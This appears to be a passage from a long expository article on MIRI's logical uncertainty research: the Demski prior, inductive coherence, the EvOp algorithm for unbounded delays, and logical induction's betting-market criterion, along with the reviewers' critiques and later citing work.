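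This depends on one draw being able to add any number of sentences. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many induction axioms. If Demski's original procedure starts from nothing, it treats these axioms independently and gives probability zero to all of them being true. A short program can print them all, so the modified prior gives a positive probability to all of them being true.

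The algorithm is impractically slow. Stage n uses 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ coin flips, so computing the probability directly means going through 2^(4ⁿ) cases, which is 65,536 at stage 2 and about 1.8 × 10^19 at stage 3. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy objected to this doubly exponential running time. Soares replied that a computable algorithm was progress, because earlier ideal methods, such as Solomonoff induction, were uncomputable.

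The same reviewer raised a problem that a faster algorithm wouldn't solve. Someone who has to act on Mₙ(φ) at an early stage can't tell how close it is to its limit, and the reviewer suspected, correctly, that no program could always tell. With such a program, one could wait until Mₙ(φ) was within 1/4 of its limit and then check whether it was above or below 1/2. That would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

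Garrabrant and colleagues admit another gap in inductive coherence. Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π at position 10^(10ⁿ) is a 7", and consider the corresponding sentences for the other nine digits. Exactly one of the ten is true, and the conditions can be extended to show that their probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit. But nothing requires each probability to approach 10%. An inductively coherent scheme could give 7 a probability of 90% at every stage and divide the rest among the other digits, as long as no quickly computable pattern of provable relations ruled this out.

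### When the answers arrive late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats learning frequencies as prediction with late feedback. A learner uses the results of small computations to predict medium-sized ones and, once those finish, uses their results to predict large ones. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the delay has no fixed limit. Soares described the intended setting as running all programs in parallel and announcing each result when it arrives, for example that program 37 has just halted with output 1 at time 10^19. The learner must predict the results of programs that come much later.

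The model has a sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … and a stream of observations, each revealing finitely many outcomes. Some outcomes may never be revealed. The learner can consult a list of forecasters f₁, f₂, f₃, …. For each outcome, a forecaster either makes a prediction based on the observations so far or abstains. A forecaster specialized in digits of π can therefore abstain on all other outcomes.

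Garrabrant and colleagues made the outcomes random, although the results of computations aren't, because nobody had a definition of the correct probability for a fact that a reasoner could compute but hasn't. If the outcomes come from a probability distribution, the correct probability of xₙ is its probability given the observations so far. A forecaster is optimal if its predictions have the lowest possible expected loss and, with probability 1, it eventually observes every outcome it predicts. The loss is squared error, so a forecaster that assigns probability p to heads loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails.

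Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster on the list. They want the regret per prediction to fall to zero, but long delays can make this impossible.

Suppose the forecasters predict a series of fair coin flips. Before seeing each result, they predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and the kth 10^(k−1) times. The optimal forecaster always answers 50%. After four coins it has made 1,111 predictions and lost 0.25 on each, a total of 277.75. A gambler who always answers "heads" with certainty loses 0 on each prediction if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. That is at least 166.75 less than the optimal forecaster lost, or about 0.15 per prediction.

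If the fourth coin lands tails, a gambler who always answers "tails" is ahead by the same margin. Each new coin outweighs everything before it, so after every coin one of the two gamblers is ahead of the optimal forecaster by at least 15% of all predictions. No other forecaster can avoid this, because doing so would require favoring the correct side of every coin. Average regret therefore can't identify the best forecaster.

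Another reviewer for Open Philanthropy doubted this argument, believing that the optimal forecaster's regret does vanish in expectation. This is true when comparing expected losses, because a gambler expects to lose 0.5 per prediction and the optimal forecaster only 0.25. But Garrabrant and colleagues use actual losses, which are all a learner has to go by. They compare the forecaster with whoever did best on the actual outcomes, and by that definition its regret doesn't vanish.

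The standard method of weighting forecasters by their past losses also fails here. Soares points out that after a coin lands heads, nearly all the weight goes to the gambler who says "heads". The combined forecast for the next coin is then nearly certain, but wrong half the time.

One could make later losses count for less, for example by dividing the loss on prediction n by n. Each coin then has roughly the same total weight, and the gamblers lose their advantage. But if the kth coin has to be predicted 10^(10^k) times, each coin still has about ten times the weight of the one before. A different discount might work for that case, but the designer would have to know the delays in advance.

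### EvOp

The gamblers gain from making many predictions about the same coin before they learn how it landed. EvOp, short for "eventually optimal", removes this advantage. When it compares two forecasters, it picks one prediction on which they disagree and waits for the outcome before picking the next. In the coin example, it makes one comparison per coin, so the thousand predictions of the fourth coin count once.

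For two forecasters fᵢ and fⱼ and a whole number m ≥ 1, EvOp selects comparisons in this way from the predictions on which the two differ by more than 1/m. With squared error, the score of fᵢ against fⱼ is the sum, over these comparisons, of

(loss of fᵢ) − (loss of fⱼ) − ε/m²,

where ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. (The printed pseudocode appears to contain a slip: it outputs k, the time when the answer arrives, where the text requires t, the position of the prediction.)

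The term ε/m² gives fᵢ an allowance. If the correct probability is q, a forecaster who answers q + d loses d² more on average than the optimal forecaster. The comparisons include only differences above 1/m, so a wrong forecaster loses on average over 1/m² more per comparison than the optimal one, and the allowance is too small to make up for this.

EvOp then gives fᵢ its worst result against any rival, which is the maximum over all j and m of

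i − j − m + (score of fᵢ against fⱼ).

EvOp follows the forecaster with the lowest maximum among those that make a prediction. The term i penalizes forecasters late in the list. Because j and m are subtracted, a rival needs more evidence to count against fᵢ if it is late in the list or differs only slightly from fᵢ. These terms also let EvOp check only finitely many forecasters and rivals at each step.

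In the coin example, the gambler's and the optimal forecaster's predictions differ by 0.5, so m = 3 includes every coin. After 100 coins, the gambler has lost about 25 more than the optimal forecaster, with a standard deviation of 5. With ε = 1/2, the allowance subtracts only 5.6, so the gambler's score is about 19 and keeps rising. But reaching 100 coins takes about 10^99 predictions.

The theorem is that if an optimal forecaster on the list makes predictions on some infinite subsequence of the outcomes, then with probability 1 the difference between its loss and EvOp's tends to 0 on that subsequence. EvOp doesn't need advance information about which forecaster is optimal or on which subsequence.

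The proof resembles the one for the Benford algorithm. First, the optimal forecaster's worst result stays below some bound. A rival can beat it by luck, but each comparison starts after the previous outcome is known, so luck can't carry over from one to the next as it does with a repeated coin. The probability that a rival ever gets far ahead falls exponentially with the size of the lead, fast enough that the sum over all j and m is finite. Second, if a forecaster keeps differing from the optimal one by more than some fixed amount, its worst result goes to infinity. Only finitely many forecasters can stay below the bound, because the worst result of fᵢ is always at least i − 1. Those that do either come to agree with the optimal forecaster or stop making predictions in the same places.

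A reviewer for Open Philanthropy found gaps in this proof. One step treated the number of comparisons as fixed although it is random, and the paper had not shown that the observations form the kind of chain the argument needs. The reviewer suspected the gaps could be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor supplied clarifications, which went into a revised version.

Garrabrant and colleagues bound how long EvOp takes, but only for a finite list of forecasters that always make predictions and keep disagreeing. Let g(n) be the latest time at which the answer to prediction n arrives, and h(n) the latest time by which the forecasters disagree again after time n. To settle on the optimal forecaster with probability at least 1 − p, EvOp may need as long as the time reached by applying g and then h repeatedly, a number of times that grows with log(1/p). (The theorem has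 log p, which is negative, but the proof gives log(1/p).) If the answer to prediction n arrives at time 2ⁿ, the first four comparisons end at times 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 at the earliest. The fifth ends no earlier than 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. If some answers never arrive, as happens when one runs arbitrary programs, g is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound.

### What EvOp needs, and what it lacks

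The guarantee applies only when the list contains an optimal forecaster. If the best forecaster on the list is good but not quite optimal, EvOp may not match it. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy thought this requirement assumed away most of the difficulty, since it amounts to supposing that some predictor that does well on short computations also does well on long ones.

The step from random outcomes to computations is also informal. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the logician Per Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence. Roughly, a sequence is random in his sense if it has every property that a program can check and that coin flips have with probability 1. The two parts of the proof describe properties of this kind, so EvOp works on such sequences. But no program can predict these sequences better than a coin, and they aren't the outputs of computations anyone wants to predict.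 The argument needs a definition of sequences that look random to forecasters with limited time, such as polynomial time. The Benford paper's irreducible patterns are one attempt for the case of a constant probability. For the general case, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest requiring every probability-1 property that one of the limited forecasters can check, but they had no satisfactory formal definition and left finding one as an open problem.

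They also wrote that most earlier work on delayed feedback assumed bounded delays. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy corrected them, pointing to a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári that allows unbounded delays. In that paper, average regret still vanishes if the delays grow more slowly than the time elapsed. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) also allows unbounded delays for a single learner that adjusts its learning rate to the delays and to the number of answers still missing. Such methods can be much more practical than EvOp when most answers arrive reasonably soon. But they can't make average regret vanish in the coin example, where 1,000 of the 1,111 answers are still missing just before the fourth coin is revealed.

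Finally, nothing in EvOp makes its predictions coherent. It may follow one forecaster on "this program halts and prints 1" and another on the negation, so the two probabilities need not sum to 1. EvOp lacks the property that the first paper established for the modified Demski prior, which in turn can't learn frequencies as EvOp does. MIRI reported that the methods for one problem didn't seem to help with the other and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile.

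## How both aims were met by logical induction

MIRI announced these two results in April 2016, but the papers describe work from 2015 and January 2016. Garrabrant had known since February how to reconcile the results.

### From the Benford test to a betting market

Garrabrant and Demski started a discussion group on logical uncertainty in Los Angeles in April 2014. When they visited MIRI that August, they discussed assigning a probability of 1/10 to a late digit of π being 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant gave the group the Benford test as a concrete version of the problem. Their attempts failed for about six months. In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, but he thought it was ugly and expected the write-up to be a chore. He asked MIRI for a summer job writing it up and became a contractor instead.

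He then noticed that the algorithm didn't obviously converge even on a single sentence, and he adjusted the framework to also cover approximations to the Demski prior. He now had one algorithm that did well on sentences that look random and another with a coherent limit, so he set out to find a single algorithm with both properties. He hoped this would force him to replace the ugly parts. In July 2015 he defined inductive coherence as a step toward this, and a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that the modified Demski prior has it.

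In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It used "sleeping experts", which are hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences on some days and abstain on others. He also noticed that a hypothesis with access to the combined prediction can abstain by copying it. Such a hypothesis is already close to a trader who doesn't trade when the market price seems right. Around December he devised a stronger version of the test, which the new algorithm failed. He solved that version in January 2016 with a lemma that Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proved for another purpose.

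In February, he saw that the Benford test and limit coherence are special cases of one property: no gambler can win without limit by betting against the algorithm's probabilities. The gambler starts with finite wealth, sees the probabilities each day and chooses when to bet. One kind of gambler can win without limit if the probabilities fail the Benford test, and another kind can if they lack a coherent limit. An algorithm that no such gambler can beat therefore passes the test and has a coherent limit.

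The group still had to show that such an algorithm exists. Taylor pointed out that they only needed to consider gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the probabilities. The same day, she and Garrabrant proved that some sequence of probabilities beats all of these gamblers, and checked that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both properties. The group spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, for much of that time unsure whether to make it public. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), published on 12 September, presented the result.

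### The criterion

Logical induction uses a market that trades shares in logical sentences. By day n, a deductive process has produced a finite set Dₙ of sentences, for example all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. The market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share of each sentence φ, and must buy and sell at that price. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.

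A trader is a program that, given n, runs in time polynomial in n and outputs a strategy for day n. The strategy turns the prices up to and including day n into buy and sell orders, which must vary continuously with the prices.

Some shares never pay out because their sentences are undecidable, and others take a very long time to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that agrees with Dₙ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

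Under this valuation, a trader can profit from logical relations even between undecidable sentences. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in Dₙ, every truth assignment consistent with Dₙ makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

The criterion relaxes the standard set by a classical argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that someone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookie can construct a Dutch book from any logical fact that the bettor doesn't know, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. A logical inductor has to withstand only betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can find, and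 may lose a limited amount even to those.

### Two traders

Suppose that the market always prices the nth Benford sentence at $0.20 on day n, and that 30.1% of these sentences are true, with no pattern a trader could use. A trader who buys one share of each sentence gains about $0.10 a share on average, so a thousand shares cost $200 and eventually pay about $301.

If the trader buys a share every day, however, it doesn't exploit the market. After a thousand days it has spent $200, and almost none of its bets have settled because the answers arrive later and later. One of the assignments still allowed makes every open sentence false, and under that assignment the trader's net worth is near −$200. As the delays grow, its worst-case net worth has no lower bound.

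The trader therefore buys at most one share at a time and waits for that bet to settle before buying again. EvOp similarly waits for one outcome before choosing the next comparison. Checking whether a bet has settled can take too long for a polynomial-time program, so on day n the trader runs the check for only n steps and treats the bet as open if there is no answer yet. This can delay the next purchase, but it never causes the trader to treat an open bet as settled.

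A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the price. It can buy a full share at prices up to $0.201, gradually less as the price rises, and nothing from $0.251, but it can't switch abruptly from one share to none at $0.25.

Another trader exploits incoherent prices. If φ and ¬φ each cost $0.60, it sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of them is true in every allowed assignment, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20. The profit is certain immediately, and the trader can repeat the trade every day while the prices stay there.

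The same trade works for "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1", but the trader needs a proof that the two exclude each other. Until the proof arrives, some allowed assignment makes both true, and the trader could lose $0.80. It has to limit its open bets the same way the trader in Benford sentences does.

Convergence also follows from a trading strategy. If the price of φ keeps falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader can buy one share each time the price is low, sell it when the price is high, and gain at least $0.20 each time.

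### Why unbeatable prices exist

The market has to set prices that depend on what the traders will do, while the traders' orders depend on the prices. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If χ costs less than that, it is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. If a trader's orders instead change continuously with the price, and it buys at some prices and sells at others, it must do neither at some price in between.

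To extend this to many sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the trader orders at that price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if a trader orders 0.301 − p shares at price p, the adjustment moves every price to 0.301, where the trader orders nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can only buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

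A computer can search for rational prices close enough to this fixed point that, under any assignment, the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n and less than $1 over all days.

This handles one trader, and the criterion concerns infinitely many. The algorithm therefore combines them into a single one:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each pair defines a trader, which does nothing on a day when the program runs out of time. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in this list.
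2. For each trader k and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b dollars. Scale down its orders whenever they could take its net worth below −b.
3. Multiply the orders of each copy by 2^(−k−b) and add them up, with trader k joining on day k.

The copies' combined losses cannot exceed $2, the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If some trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too, and the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, so it also exploits the market. But the algorithm sets its prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1. Therefore, no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the traders as mostly trading with each other, without getting much of the market's money.

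### The Benford test, with a new definition

The trader in Benford sentences skips most of them while it waits, so it makes money only if 30.1% of the sentences it buys are true. The definition of a pseudorandom sequence in *Logical Induction* guarantees this. A weighting gives each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to infinity. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p for every weighting that a polynomial-time program can write down as a continuous function of the prices so far. The sizes of the trader's purchases are one such weighting.

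The theorem is that if the sequence is quickly computable and pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. The proof uses the trader described above. If the price is below p − ε infinitely often, the number of shares the trader has bought grows without limit, and its net worth eventually exceeds −1 plus ε/4 times that number. A similar trader sells when the price is too high.

This definition allows any rate of convergence to p, whereas an irreducible pattern must approach p about as fast as coin flips would. It also lets the weightings use the market's prices, which may take far longer than polynomial time to compute, so whether a sequence counts as pseudorandom depends on the particular logical inductor. The Benford test also limits the running time of the algorithm itself, which the logical induction criterion doesn't.

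Under the new definition of a pattern, logical induction gives a positive answer to Question 6.3, on combining the generalized Benford test with convergence, and to Question 6.5, on making the limit coherent. The theorem doesn't automatically cover the exact 2015 wording of these questions, which has its own time limits and definition of a pattern. It also leaves the conjecture about the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 unproved, and those digits now have to look random even to programs with access to the market's prices.

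A trader who holds only one open share at a time would be stuck forever after buying a share in an undecidable sentence, much as the Benford algorithm stops counting at such a sentence. The theorem avoids this by assuming that every sentence in the sequence is decidable.

### Inductive coherence

A logical inductor meets all three conditions of inductive coherence. The price of a contradiction tends to 0, because otherwise a trader could keep selling it. If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true for each n, the sum of their prices must tend to 1, or a trader could buy or sell all three at a profit.

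The remaining condition is that Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each φₙ provably implies the next. Let P∞(φ) be the limit of the price of φ. These limits are coherent, so P∞(φₙ) never decreases as n grows. It also can't exceed 1, so it converges to some number p. By a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call affine coherence, the diagonal prices Pₙ(φₙ) must eventually stay arbitrarily close to the range in which the values P∞(φₙ) settle, so they converge to p too.

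Logical inductors also provide a guarantee that inductive coherence does not. If the digits of π are pseudorandom, the price of each possible value of a digit must approach 10% for later and later digits.

Logical inductors also keep useful features of the Demski prior. If the theory an inductor starts with doesn't refute φ, the limiting probability of φ is at least C·2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that starts with pure logic also gives a positive limiting probability to all the axioms of ZFC holding together. But it can't become certain of every true general claim as confirmed instances accumulate, because Sawin and Demski's theorem rules that out for any computable method with these properties.

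### EvOp's guarantee

In the repeated-coins example, the proportion of true sentences never settles, so the basic definition of pseudorandomness doesn't apply. Garrabrant and colleagues use a logical version of the example in which late digits of π replace the coins, and each digit decides the truth of a whole group of sentences.

To deal with this, "Logical Induction" considers only patient weightings, which put a limited total weight on the sentences between day n and a later day f(n). If f(n) is late enough for the answer to arrive, a patient weighting can't count the same coin a thousand times. The sentences then qualify as pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, and their prices approach $0.50.

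The general theorem also allows the right probability to change from one sentence to the next. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be probabilities that a polynomial-time program can write down using the market's prices. If no patient weighting gives a lasting average difference between these probabilities and the truth values of the sentences φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ tends to 0. The program corresponds to EvOp's optimal forecaster.

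This is a close counterpart of EvOp's guarantee, but EvOp predicts random outcomes with any list of forecasters its user supplies, while a logical inductor predicts decidable sentences and automatically competes with every polynomial-time method. The definition based on patient weightings also gives a precise meaning to "looks random to a limited forecaster", a problem the paper on EvOp had left open.

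### Costs

The algorithm is extremely slow. To test a single candidate set of prices for 50 sentences, it may have to check 2^50 truth assignments, or about 10^15. The exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and rational numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction and don't intend it for practical use. It also has no way to prioritize questions, so a user who needs one particular answer can't direct computation toward it.

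Convergence can take arbitrarily long, and no program can compute a general bound on how long. Much as with the modified Demski prior, such a bound would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

The criterion also does not constrain prices on any particular day. If someone sets every price to 0 on day 23 and restores the algorithm on day 24, the result is still a logical inductor.

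### Outside views and later work

Open Philanthropy had four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts review MIRI's recent papers. Their verdicts on the two April papers were lukewarm. One outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" with *Inductive Coherence*, and another thought the paper on delayed feedback added very little to existing knowledge. Soares largely agreed, and had predicted that outside reviewers would most likely say "meh" to both. He replied that the papers were interesting mainly in combination, because attempts to unite their advantages had led to logical induction.

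One of the advisers had a deeper objection, which also applies to logical induction. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and doubted that behavior in the limit was the right thing to study. An inductively coherent system with limited computing resources could assign probability 1 to a statement it hadn't proved. Soares answered that MIRI was using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and that other researchers were already well placed to study practical systems. His answer explains MIRI's priorities, but it doesn't guarantee that any fixed system behaves reasonably.

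A week after publication, Yuan (2016) welcomed the work in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog, and hoped it might shed light on the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians make about conjectures. In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield objected that mathematicians base such judgments largely on analogies between areas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor learns an analogy if a fast program can list two sequences of sentences whose truth values usually match. Mike Shulman, another commenter, found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies take that form.

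Researchers later pointed out that the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor, P∞, don't themselves satisfy the criterion. If a market used P∞ as its prices from the first day and never changed them, some trader could exploit it.

Recent papers still refer to logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which studies a form of induction that Garrabrant connected with sleeping experts in 2015, also cites it.

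*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a similar betting test to language models. It treats a model's probabilities for a finite set of statements with known logical relations as prices. The model's score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by trading at most one share in total, and a stricter version limits the kinds of trades allowed. A model that gives 60% to both a statement and its negation scores 0.10, because the trader can sell half a share of each. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test measures the coherence of a fixed system at one time. It counts only guaranteed profits, so a model could pass it while giving every late digit of π the wrong probability.
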